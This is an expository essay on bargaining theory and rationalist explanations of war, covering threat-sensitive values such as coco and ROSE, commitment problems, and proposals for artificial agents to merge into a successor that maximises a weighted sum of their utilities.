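The coco value counts a player's power to do harm as part of what their position is worth. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, study a related value for games with any number of players, which also depends on the players' ability to threaten each other. In a working paper on the same subject, they write that there are many "spoilers" whose positions are valuable because they can inflict losses on others. Counting the power to do harm is plausible as a description of bargaining power,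 but adopting it as a rule gives agents a reason to become spoilers.

Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) uses a similar decomposition of bargaining problems to give a new characterisation of Nash's original solution. It bases a "coco axiom" on the decomposition, and the Nash solution is the only solution that satisfies this axiom and doesn't depend on the choice of utility scale. The result offers some support to people who accept Nash's solution but doubt the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A and B can't use it to choose a disagreement point, though, because a bargaining problem already includes one.

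### War as an outside option

The calculations that gave A 0.58 assumed that a failure to agree leads to war. But if B refuses an offer, A could make another one instead of attacking. In their 1986 comparison of bargaining models, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky distinguished the disagreement point from an outside option, which an agent can take by leaving the talks. In their account, when impatience drives the agents to settle, the disagreement point is what they get while they continue to disagree. An outside option only sets a lower limit on what its owner will accept.

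Suppose A and B take turns making offers while the stock lies unused, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. War cannot start by accident, but an agent that has just received an offer may attack instead of accepting it or making a counteroffer. If neither agent could attack, the agent making the first offer would keep about 0.5025 and the other would get about 0.4975.

The option to attack doesn't change the outcome here. If A refuses an offer and continues the talks, it can expect about 0.4975, which is more than the 0.48 it expects from war. A therefore has no reason to attack, and since B knows this, B doesn't improve its offer. As the delay between offers shrinks, the shares approach 0.5 each, which is also the Nash solution when the disagreement point is (0, 0).

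War would make a difference if A were stronger. With a 0.7 chance of winning, A would expect 0.56 from war, so B would have to give it at least that much but would have no reason to give it much more. If war were instead the disagreement point, A would get 0.56 plus half of the 0.2 that peace saves, or 0.66.

The right treatment depends on how a war would start. If every refusal carries a risk of war that neither agent can control, as in the earlier version of this game, war is the disagreement point and A gets 0.58. If war starts only when one of them chooses it, war is an outside option and they divide the stock evenly. A could turn its outside option into a threat by binding itself to attack after a refusal. A's military advantage is the same in every case, but A gets the extra 0.08 only when there is such a risk or commitment.

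This also weakens the common assumption that two agents should divide things according to their chances of winning a war. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning but war is only an outside option, B can point out that A would rather keep talking than fight.

### Attempts to exclude extortion

Most people would distinguish B's willingness to fight for the stock from its plan to burn it. One test is what B would do if it knew that A would ignore the threat. B would still fight, because it expects 0.32 from an ordinary war, but it would have no reason to adopt the scorched-earth plan, whose only purpose is to change A's behaviour. A would be better off if it could convince B in advance that A would not give in, though B may try to commit itself first. Several writers have instead tried to choose a disagreement point, or a bargaining rule, that gives threats of this kind no effect.

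The philosopher David Gauthier did this as part of an argument that self-interested agents have reason to accept moral constraints. His agents are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly, but well enough to avoid many of the agents who would cheat them. An agent disposed to keep fair agreements therefore gets more chances to cooperate, which can outweigh what it loses by keeping them.

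Gauthier also restricts how agents may reach the positions from which they bargain. Under his Lockean proviso, an agent may not make another agent worse off than if the two had never interacted just to improve its own position. It may do so only to avoid becoming worse off itself. For example, masters might offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves keep working for them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than they are now, because coercion burdens both. But the slaves' present situation is a result of coercion, so Gauthier doesn't accept it as the baseline.

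The proviso excludes B's scorched-earth plan, which harms A and leaves B worse off than ordinary fighting would. It is less useful for judging the war itself. Either agent would have the whole stock if the other didn't exist, so each could argue that it is fighting only to avoid being worse off than it would have been alone.

Gauthier excludes threats because a rational agent would not carry them out, and because all agents would do better if nobody made them. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, since agents that can bind themselves to keep agreements against their interests could presumably bind themselves to carry out threats that are too. The second explains why agents of similar strength might agree to give up threats before they know who would benefit from making them. A strong agent that already knows it would benefit has less reason to agree. The proviso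 also applies only between agents that want to cooperate, so it doesn't protect an agent with nothing to offer.

In *Gains from trade*, the AI safety writer Stuart Armstrong uses a default point to separate threats from offers. He would want another agent to be able to make him credible offers but not credible threats, because a credible threat would worsen his default. He doesn't settle where the default comes from. His proposed bargaining rule rescales each agent's utility to be 0 at the default and 1 if that agent had complete control over the other's decisions. The agents then maximise the sum of their rescaled utilities.

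Readers of the post found that agents could have a reason to protect a favourable default by refusing a change that would give everyone more to start with. Suppose Alice owns 1.1 units of a resource, Carol owns 1, and both value every unit equally. Getting everything would gain Alice 1 unit or Carol 1.1, so after rescaling, each unit counts for slightly more when Alice has it, and the sum is largest if she gets everything. Now suppose that before they bargain, Alice can do something that brings her 0.1 units and Carol 0.3. Carol would then own 1.3 units to Alice's 1.2, and the rule would give everything to Carol, so Alice refuses.

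The problem is extreme under Armstrong's rule, but it also occurs in a milder form under the Nash solution. Suppose a treaty on weapons would make war less destructive, raising its value by 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B. A's share of the final deal would fall from 0.58 to 0.56, so A would oppose the treaty. The agents could prevent this by fixing the default before either can change it, but they would then have to agree on the date.

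Even if nobody can move the default, an agent can still manipulate the bargain by lying about its preferences. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) considers an agent that knows everyone's preferences and can lie about its own. It can pick any available outcome that both agents prefer to the default, and get it by claiming that it would rather have no deal than any of the alternatives. Suppose that A and B can choose among deals that give A 0.50, 0.58 or 0.66. A claims that it would much rather fight than accept 0.50 or 0.58. The only deal that still seems to benefit both is 0.66, which is 0.02 better than war for B. If lotteries are possible, A must claim to dislike the other deals so much that mixing them in doesn't help.

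The trick works against the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Armstrong's own rule. He makes the same argument in *Lying in negotiations* for a disagreement point that the liar can't change. If both agents lie like this, they usually reach no deal. Full information prevents the lie, but an agent can still rewrite its own preferences to make the claim true. An opponent that reads those preferences correctly then faces the same choice.

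### Fallbacks that ignore some threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the forum writer Diffractor objects that the coco value encourages agents to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. If A acquires a weapon that it is indifferent to using, but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value lets A demand $500.

Diffractor traces this to one of the axioms behind the coco value, which says that extra actions never make an agent worse off. The game of Chicken shows why we might reject it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If we add a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the driver may do worse. Under the axiom, an agent that could do many things must get at least as much as one that can only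 cause harm. Diffractor thinks we might pay someone who can't help harming us without wanting to pay someone who could easily stop.

Diffractor first suggests using an equilibrium as the disagreement point and then dividing the gains equally. At an equilibrium, neither agent would regret its fallback action if the talks failed. In the war example, B would not burn the stock, so its plan to do so has no effect and A still gets 0.58. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the agents coordinate by following a shared random signal. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

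But many games have several equilibria, and some of these still contain threats. Suppose B's plan would also destroy enough of A's other property that A would rather give up the stock than fight. Then in one equilibrium, A leaves the stock alone and B gets all of it. B's threat is part of its best reply because B never has to burn anything. If the agents use this equilibrium as their disagreement point, there are no gains left to divide and A gets nothing. Ordinary war is also an equilibrium, and it would give A 0.58.

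A commenter on the post objects that if an agent chooses its entire policy in advance, and going straight in Chicken makes the other driver swerve, then going straight is its best policy. The other driver therefore can't dismiss going straight as a threat the agent wouldn't carry out. The commenter also suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining fails, but agents that always reach agreement would never observe this.

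In Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), an imagined coin toss decides which agent moves first. That agent commits to an action, assuming the other will reply with whatever is best for itself. It then pays the other agent just enough to choose the reply with the highest joint total, and keeps the rest. If a different pair of actions would produce a higher total, the other agent gets the difference. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two results of the toss.

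In the war example, if A has the initiative, it claims the stock and gives B the 0.32 that B could get by fighting, which leaves A with 0.68. If B has the initiative, it gives A 0.48. A's average over the two cases is 0.58, the same as its coco value.

The coco and ROSE values differ once the agents have weapons. Suppose B gets a device that can destroy 0.3 worth of A's other property whatever A does. B's share rises by 0.15, to 0.57, under the coco value but stays at 0.42 under the ROSE value. Using the device would lower the joint total by as much as it lowers what A can get by fighting, so B could not extract any more from A.

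Diffractor admits that the ROSE value doesn't handle conditional threats as well. The scorched-earth plan is a conditional threat because it harms A only if A fights. If B has the initiative and adopts this plan, A can get only 0.20 by fighting, so B gives A 0.20 and keeps 0.80. If A has the initiative, nothing changes, because B would reply in its own interest and not burn the stock. On average, A gets 0.44 and B gets 0.56. B therefore gains 0.14 from the plan under the ROSE value, compared with only 0.03 under the coco value, which accounts for how much the plan would hurt B.

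The ROSE value limits what B can gain by making such a threat worse. B can take at most the whole stock when it has the initiative, whereas under the coco value the payment B receives keeps growing with the harm it can do. If both agents develop bad enough conditional threats, whoever has the initiative takes the whole stock, and each gets 0.5 on average.

Ignoring threats that an agent loses nothing by carrying out also has a drawback in ordinary trade. One of Diffractor's readers gives the example of a baker who has already made some bread and can either sell it to Alice or throw it away. The baker has no use for the bread, so he loses nothing by refusing to sell, and the ROSE value ignores that threat just as it would ignore a weapon he could use without loss. Alice therefore gets nearly all the benefit and pays him one cent. If the ingredients cost $1, he needs to phone her before he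 bakes, when he can still save the dollar by not baking, and get her to commit to paying $1.01.

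## Why fully informed agents might still fight

The rules for choosing a deal assume that the agents will make one. Yet wars happen even though both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy part of what they are fighting over. Fearon calls this the central puzzle about war. Both sides would have done better to accept the war's final result without fighting. An explanation of war between rational agents therefore has to identify what stopped them from making such a deal. It isn't enough to show that each side expected to gain from fighting, or that there was no higher authority to stop them.

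### The bargaining range

Fearon's argument that a better deal exists has four premises:

- There is a true probability *p* that A would win, and both agents know it.
- War costs each agent something, *c*ₐ for A and *c*ᵦ for B.
- The agents can divide the stakes in any proportion.
- Neither agent likes risk for its own sake.

If both agents are risk-neutral, A prefers any share *x* above its war payoff of *p* − *c*ₐ. B's war payoff is 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ and a deal gives it 1 − *x*, so B prefers any *x* below *p* + *c*ᵦ. Every share between these limits beats war for both agents, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ, the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever war is costly. For A and B, it runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

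Risk aversion widens the range. The risk-averse B in the earlier example would accept as little as 0.128, so A's share could be as high as 0.872. There would be a range even if war destroyed nothing, because B would still accept less than its expected share from war to avoid the gamble.

A taste for risk can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose that each agent's utility is the square of its share. War then gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8², or 0.384, the same as a guaranteed share of about 0.62. For B, war is as good as a guaranteed share of about 0.51. These shares add up to 1.13, so no division of the stock can be as good as war for both agents. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, since someone who keeps accepting such gambles can expect to lose both the state and power. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

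### Drawing lots instead of fighting

When the agents can't divide the stakes, drawing lots can preserve the range. If A and B simply gave the whole stock to one of them, the other would get nothing and would rather fight. A draw that gives A a 60% chance of the whole stock is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 from war. Each agent has the same chance of winning as in a war, but the winner gets the whole stock instead of four fifths of it.

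Powell shows that this holds for any costly war between agents that agree on the odds, whatever their attitudes to risk. The two risk-lovers in the previous example could draw lots, which would give A an expected utility of 0.6 instead of 0.384 and B 0.4 instead of 0.256.

Fearon had already suggested that lotteries, taking turns or payments could make most disputes divisible. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. But in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate as king. Fearon concluded that indivisible stakes could explain a war in principle, but that the real obstacle to compromise was usually something else, often domestic politics.

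Powell argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war even in principle. The problem is that the loser may not honour the draw. Losing leaves an agent with nothing, so it has a reason to fight: B would expect 0.32 from attacking, and A would expect 0.48. An ordinary division of 0.58 and 0.42 avoids this problem because each agent holds more than it could expect from war. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing side can't go to court afterwards.

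War settles the dispute because, in this model, the loser can no longer fight, whereas a draw leaves both agents armed. The agents therefore face a commitment problem: both prefer some agreement to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break the agreement, and nothing would force that agent to keep it.

### Shifts in power

Commitment problems can also arise when the agents can divide the stakes as they like. Suppose A and B have a new stock of size 1 to divide in each of two periods, and neither discounts the future. A would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. The winner keeps everything from then on, but war destroys 20% of it.

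If A fights now, it has a 0.9 chance of getting 80% of both stocks, so war is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to A. To keep the peace, B can give A all of the first stock. But in the second period B would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war, so war would then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to B. B won't accept less than that, so A can expect at most 0.36 of the second stock.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
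| War now | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Peace, with the largest concessions B would still honour later | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2 |
| A binding promise of the whole first stock and half of the second | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

Both agents would be better off than in a war if B promised not to fight and kept its promise. But B would have a reason to break it in the second period, because fighting would then be worth more to B than its half of the stock. A foresees this and therefore fights. If B could bind itself, for instance by merging with A into a successor that follows agreed terms, there would be no war.

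The figure of 1.36 is also a high estimate of what peace is worth to A, because it includes the whole saving from peace in the second period. If B can make the final offer in that period, A gets only its war payoff of 0.16 from the second stock, and peace is worth at most 1.16 to A.

Powell shows that, in general, peace fails if the amount the rising agent can secure by fighting increases by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what remains after each agent gets what it could secure by fighting now. In the example, the surplus is 2 − 1.44 − 0.16 = 0.40, while B's war payoff rises by 0.48, from 0.16 to 0.64. B could offer enough to prevent the war if A's later chance of winning were at least 0.3, or if war destroyed a quarter of the stocks.

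The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose there are three periods, each with a new stock of 1. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.2 after the first period and stays there, war now is worth 2.16 to A and peace at most 1.72, so A does better by fighting. If it drops to 0.55 in the second period and to 0.2 in the third, peace can give A up to 2.28, which is more than war. A is still strong enough in the second period to hold B to part of the bargain, so B can credibly offer more at the start.

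In such a war, the declining agent, A, attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once B was stronger. Fearon points out that A doesn't need to fear a later attack. A doesn't need to doubt B's intentions either. Both agents understand each other perfectly, and better information about B's growth would only make A more certain that it should fight.

B may therefore gain by limiting its own growth. If it could verifiably give up enough future strength to leave A with a 0.35 chance of winning a later war, B would have to leave A at least 0.44 of the second stock, but it could keep up to 0.56, compared with the 0.16 it expects from war. Fearon interprets an old European practice as an example of this, in which states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals, keeping any one power from becoming too strong.

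Sometimes the deal itself causes the shift in power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed territory was also a source of military strength. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found in a later model that this doesn't lead to war if small transfers of territory cause only small changes in strength, because the states can move to a new division in steps. But transferring a mountain pass or river may cause a sudden jump in strength. In Powell's version, when the states are very patient, war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the conceding state makes the offers, war is certain only if the other state's chance of winning jumps by at least 0.25. If the state demanding the concessions makes the offers, a smaller jump can be enough.

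Powell thinks that ignorance is a poor explanation for some real wars. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, although the fighters had usually learned a great deal about each other long before the end. Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted before it went to war in 1939, and it fought because it was unwilling to give him that. Powell admits that Hitler might not have invaded Poland that year if he had been sure that Britain would fight, but argues that war would still have come later. These cases suggest that learning about an opponent doesn't always bring peace, although they don't isolate shifting power as the cause.

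### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares states facing a first-strike advantage to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate later.

Suppose that attacking first adds 0.15 to either agent's chance of winning. A then expects 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from a first strike, and B expects 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. These add up to 1.04, so any division leaves at least one agent with a reason to attack. Peace is possible only if the advantage is no larger than 0.125. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since an agent that decides to keep bargaining gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

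The advantage has this effect only if it changes the odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the bargaining range narrows but doesn't disappear. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can even widen the range if states care mainly about survival.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. Agents that predict each other would gain less from striking first, to the extent that the advantage depends on surprise. Foresight would help the agent under attack less if it couldn't move or protect its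 weapons in time.

### The cost of staying armed

So far the agents have not had to spend anything on weapons. In another of Powell's models, each state has to divide its resources between consumption and arms in every period, and a state that stops arming invites an attack. Keeping the peace can therefore use up more resources than going to war.

Suppose that A and B share a stock of 1 in every period, and each must spend 0.12 of it on arms to deter the other, which leaves them 0.76 to consume. War would permanently reduce the stock to 0.8, but the winner would no longer need weapons and could consume all of it. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and both agents are very patient, war is worth about 0.48 per period to A and 0.32 to B. These add up to 0.8, so no division of the 0.76 available in peace can give both agents as much as they expect from war.

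In 1953, President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the permanent cost of deterrence would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start a war at the best moment.

Mutual disarmament would be better for both agents than either war or an arms race. But each would then have a reason to rearm secretly and attack, so this too is a commitment problem. If each agent could detect rearmament early enough to respond, both could keep fewer weapons, and peace might again be better for both than war.

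### Fighting for fear of a worse settlement

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that fully informed states may fight even if power never shifts and fighting brings them only losses. In the model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a flow of benefits. After each refusal, they can either keep the existing division for a round or fight. Both would rather not fight, and peace is always possible.

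For example, suppose that A and B each currently get 0.5 per round, and that each can hold the other to 0.1 per round by fighting. If the agents are very patient and equally patient, then under Slantchev's formulas they can settle on almost any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose both agents expect to fight for ten rounds and then settle for 0.5 each. They also expect that if either agent stops fighting early, the settlement will give that agent only about 0.3. A patient agent would rather fight for ten rounds and get 0.5 from then on than get 0.3 for good, so each agent's plan is a best reply to the other's.

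Both would prefer to agree on 0.5 immediately, but neither can stop early without getting worse terms. The threat is credible in the usual game-theoretic sense, because even after a violation neither would gain by departing from the plan.

In this model, an agent's ability to hurt its opponent raises the best terms it can hope for, and its ability to withstand attacks raises the worst terms it can be made to accept. Slantchev's example is Japan, whose leaders chose in June 1945 to keep fighting. Few expected to win, but many hoped that heavy American losses would bring better terms. They surrendered in August after deciding that their army couldn't inflict such losses. Slantchev acknowledges that his model doesn't explain this change. Japan is also an imperfect example of fully informed agents fighting, because its leaders had misjudged their own strength.

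Powell considers equilibria like these a weak explanation for war unless some theory tells us why the agents would end up in one that is worse for both. This objection is reasonable if the agents can talk freely, since they could agree to skip the ten rounds. But it assumes they can change their expectations together, and accurate prediction alone doesn't let them do that.

### How fighting can solve a commitment problem

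In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the commitment account of why wars start doesn't explain why they stop. In the two-period example, war solves the commitment problem by eliminating one of the agents. But 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. If A and B stop fighting while both are still armed, the same temptation to break a deal should remain. If they can make peace despite that temptation, it is hard to see how it caused the war.

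Their solution is that fighting destroys some of what makes an attack tempting. They model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. An agent that attacks while the other is at peace has some chance of making the other collapse and taking everything that is left. We can build an example from the conditions that Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) give for two equal agents in a draft of the same work.

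Suppose each agent loses one unit of resources in every battle, and a surprise attack has a 0.3 chance of making the victim collapse. If both agents attack, each has a 0.15 chance of collapsing. They have nothing else to fight over.

| Each agent has | Value of a surprise attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.9 | Peace |
| 5 units | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 | A battle |
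| 6 units | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | Peace |

With five units each, both agents attack, even though each expects to end up with only four as a result. If neither collapses, each has four units left. There is now less to win, so attacking is no longer worthwhile and they make peace.

The agents also keep the peace when they have six units each, because a failed attack would leave both with five. They would then fight again, which is worth only four units to each. An agent with five units doesn't face this deterrent, since a failed attack would leave both with four and they would settle at once. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that the desire for peace can undermine peace, because an agent known to settle quickly can't threaten its attacker with a long war.

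They count a threat as credible only if, when the time comes to carry it out, there is no other equilibrium that both agents would prefer. This stricter test would also exclude the ten rounds of fighting in the previous example. Their answer to the original objection works best when the temptation comes from surprise attacks. They expect it to apply more widely because Powell showed that the different commitment problems share a structure. But a war against a rising agent might not remove the cause of its growth, and the agents would then face the same problem again.

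### Whether agents would reveal their strength

All these agents had full information, but real agents have to get it from each other. Fearon argues that private information can't explain a war by itself, since both sides would gain by sharing it and finding a deal. We also need to know why they don't share it.

One reason is that each side can gain by lying. If a state could get better terms just by saying it was ready to fight, every state would say so, and nobody would learn anything from it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is costly, but it can also make war more likely.

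Artificial agents that could read each other's source code might solve this problem, because they could prove what they claimed. But a true and believable disclosure can still harm the agent that makes it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia might have become more willing to compromise, but Russia could also have prepared for the attack.

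In the example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that A has a secret plan that raises its probability of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. With the plan, war is worth 0.60 to A and 0.20 to B. B doesn't know whether the plan exists and can make one final offer. Offering 0.60 would avoid war for certain and leave B with 0.40. Offering 0.48 leaves B with 0.52 if A has no plan but leads to war if A has one, so B gets 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.456 on average. B therefore offers 0.48 and accepts a 20% risk of war.

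If A has the plan, A could prevent the war by revealing it. But B would then prepare for the attack. If those preparations brought A's chance of winning back down to 0.6, B would still offer only 0.48. A would rather keep the plan secret and fight for 0.60.

One proposed remedy is to agree on binding terms before anyone reveals private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study agents that can make disclosing their private information conditional on each other's commitments. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes as efficient as if they had known the information from the start.

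In the example, B could bind itself to give A 0.62 if A proves that it has the plan, and 0.48 otherwise. If A has the plan, it would reveal it, because 0.62 is better than the 0.60 it expects from war. B would get 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.492 on average, which is more than the 0.456 it expects without the arrangement. B must be unable to withdraw its offer after seeing the plan, or A would again have reason to hide it.

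The remedy therefore requires the ability to make binding promises, which would also prevent the war between a rising and a declining agent. B must also be able to verify the plan, and B may use what it learned in a later dispute that the agreement doesn't cover. The agents could still make incompatible demands about how to divide the gains from disclosure.

### Conflicts within each side

The bargaining range depends on what war and peace are worth to each side as a whole. Fearon treats each state as a single actor, and says this leaves out a cause of war that he considers very important in practice. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

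Powell models this with a state made up of two factions. The faction in power decides whether to fight and takes most of what the state gets, but must leave some to the other faction. Suppose A is such a state and the faction in power takes 90%. That faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if A makes peace, and a 90% chance if A fights and wins. If A loses, neither faction gets anything.

The most that B would give A to avoid war is 0.68. A's leaders would get 90% of this if they stayed in power and 10% if they didn't, or 0.34 on average. Winning a war would give A 0.8, of which the leaders could expect 82%. Since A wins with probability 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.82 to them, or about 0.39. So they choose to fight, although A as a whole would do better under any deal in the bargaining range.

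The rest of A would benefit from promising the leaders a larger share in return for peace, which they would keep even if they later lost power. But once the other faction was in charge, it would have no reason to keep the promise. An artificial agent with a single goal would not be divided in this way, but if it bargained for a divided government or company, the faction that controlled it could still instruct it to refuse the deal.

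## Merging into one agent with a combined utility function

In the two-period example, A attacks because B can't commit to keeping a promise once it becomes stronger. That problem would disappear if neither agent kept any forces of its own. In a merger, the agents hand their resources to one successor that follows a decision rule they agreed on. Writers on artificial agents have proposed merging both as an alternative to war and as an improvement on treaties.

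### From trading to merging

In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, which arise because a company's employees have interests of their own.

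Dai thinks AIs could merge without ongoing agency costs. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The original AIs would only have to check the new one while they were building it, which Dai expects to be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. He conjectures that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily until only one is left.

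Minds that can't merge might still be able to modify themselves. Dai suggests that each could adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they all do it. This process might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

The writer Scott Alexander later described such a merger, which forum writers call a "values handshake", between two superintelligences. An AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one built by aliens wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, both will spend resources on weapons, the winner may be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser may destroy everything beyond its conqueror's reach. If both predict that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could instead replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

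Alexander compares merging with a treaty that gives each AI half of the universe. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a single successor can use each resource for the product it suits better. For example, suppose resource X is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, while resource Y is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If a treaty gives each agent half of both resources, each gets 2. A successor that uses X for A's goal and Y for B's gives each 3. The agents could get the same result by trading A's half of Y for B's half of X, so merging has an advantage only to the extent that trading uses up resources or the treaty is crude.

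The savings on enforcement may be larger. In the earlier example of an armed peace, A and B each spent 0.12 of the stock every period to deter the other. A merged successor would need weapons only against outsiders. It could also carry out the division that B couldn't credibly promise in the two-period example, because B would no longer have its own army when the second stock arrived. But the handover itself shifts power, so the agents would have to build and equip the successor without giving either of them a chance to cheat.

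All of this assumes that the agents have utility functions they can find and combine. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If they don't, proposing that they merge them is little better than proposing that humans do. The post also compares reading an AI's source code to reading a person's MRI scan. But the agents might not need an explicit formula. If they could isolate the parts of their neural networks that evaluate outcomes, the successor could use a weighted average of those parts' outputs. This would take a much better understanding of the networks, and the agents would still have to choose the weights.

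### Why the rule might be a weighted sum

A weighted sum combines two agents' utility functions by multiplying each agent's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results. There is a geometric reason to expect a combined utility function to take this form. If we graph the feasible set with one agent's utility on each axis, the outcomes that both agents prefer to a given point on the Pareto frontier lie above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the point with the feasible set on one side and the better outcomes on the other. The line's equation is *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ = *c*, where neither weight is negative. No feasible outcome lies beyond the line, so none has a larger weighted sum than that point.

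Conversely, maximising a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities always gives an efficient outcome if both weights are positive, because any feasible outcome that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a larger weighted sum.

The first half of this argument requires convexity. Suppose the only outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and lotteries are impossible. The third outcome is efficient, but no weights would make a successor choose it, because one of the other two always has a larger weighted sum. If lotteries are possible, a coin toss between the first two gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so the third outcome is no longer efficient.

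Treutlein (2023) studies in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* how agents with different values might compromise even if they live in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. He notes that the weights are unique where the frontier is smooth, but that a range of weights can lead to the same outcome where it has a corner. The frontier we used earlier to compare bargaining rules, which joins (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) with straight lines, has a corner at (0.5, 1). A successor would choose that corner whenever agent 1's weight is less than twice agent 2's. When it is exactly twice as large, every outcome between (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) has the same weighted sum, including the Nash solution (0.5, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (2/3, 2/3). Two agents who disagreed about which of these rules to use could therefore agree on weights of 2 and 1 without settling their dispute.

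The geometric argument finds weights for one outcome at a time, so it doesn't show that a successor should use a weighted sum for all its decisions. For that we need a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 as part of an argument for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves it using little more than coin tosses. Applied to a merger, the theorem has two premises. The first is that both agents and their successor evaluate lotteries by expected utility. The second is a Pareto condition: if both agents are indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is too, and if one agent prefers the first lottery and the other doesn't prefer the second, the successor prefers the first.

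To see how the proof works, let each agent's utility be 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets the whole stock. We want to know how the successor values an outcome that gives A 0.3 and B 0.4. Compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives A 0.3 and B 0.4, and tails gives both of them nothing.
- In the second, heads gives A 0.3 and B nothing, and tails gives B 0.4 and A nothing.

Each toss is worth 0.15 to A and 0.2 to B, so both agents are indifferent between the tosses, and the successor must be too. If we set the successor's utility to 0 when both agents get nothing, its utility for the joint outcome must equal the sum of its utilities for the two separate outcomes.

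Let *w* be the successor's utility when A gets the whole stock, and *v* its utility when B does. A is indifferent between 0.3 for certain and a 30% chance of the whole stock. If B gets nothing either way, the successor must also be indifferent, so it values giving A 0.3 at 0.3*w*. Likewise, it values giving B 0.4 at 0.4*v*. Its utility for the joint outcome is therefore 0.3*w* + 0.4*v*, and the same steps work for any other pair of numbers.

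According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later writers found several valid proofs. His first version also used a weaker Pareto condition that covers only indifference. That is enough to produce a weighted sum, but positive weights require the stronger condition.

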